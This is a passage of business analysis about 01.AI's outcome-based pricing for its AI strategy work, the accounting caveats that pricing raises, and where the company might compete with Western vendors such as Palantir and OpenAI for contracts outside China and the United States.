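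This removes much of the contrast Lee draws between 01.AI, which builds systems, and consultants, who leave slides. His argument on price is better. He told Olcott that 01.AI charges enough for the strategy work to recover its costs and gets nothing more if there is no business result. A nervous chief executive would find that much more attractive than a large fixed fee.

Charging for results isn't unique to 01.AI. McKinsey says that about a quarter of its fees now depend on results. This pricing also conflicts with Lee's emphasis on orders. If payment depends on a business result, the signed value of a contract is partly a forecast, and accounting rules let 01.AI book the uncertain part as revenue only when it is highly unlikely to have to reverse it later. Lee may have been describing only some of the contracts. Under those contracts, 01.AI could earn a bonus for gains its software didn't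 cause, such as when a rise in the price of copper improves a mine's results.

### Where they would meet in a bid

01.AI is not publicly known to have competed with any of these Western companies for the same contract. Lee prefers to negotiate before a client invites bids, so any such competition would probably leave little public trace.

01.AI and many Western vendors operate in different markets. 01.AI stays out of the United States and does not pursue Europe, while Palantir, OpenAI and Anthropic stay out of China. Western defence contracts are closed to 01.AI in practice.

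01.AI has come closest to a public contest with a Western vendor in Kazakhstan's schools, where the government bought a chatbot for teachers from OpenAI and 01.AI is building the platform for pupils. Splitting the work this way may be common in countries that want good relations with both Washington and Beijing. It suits 01.AI, which can win part of the work without proving that its product is the best.

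01.AI is most likely to compete directly with Western vendors for rich clients outside China and the United States, namely Gulf governments, South-East Asian conglomerates and multinationals with offices on several continents. Two of its unnamed clients, an international energy group and a multinational insurer, are in the last group. Unlike a city in Sichuan, they could probably have hired Palantir or Accenture. If either client agrees to be named, it would also be useful to ask which other suppliers it considered, and whether it chose 01.AI for its quality, for its price or because Lee knew the chief executive.
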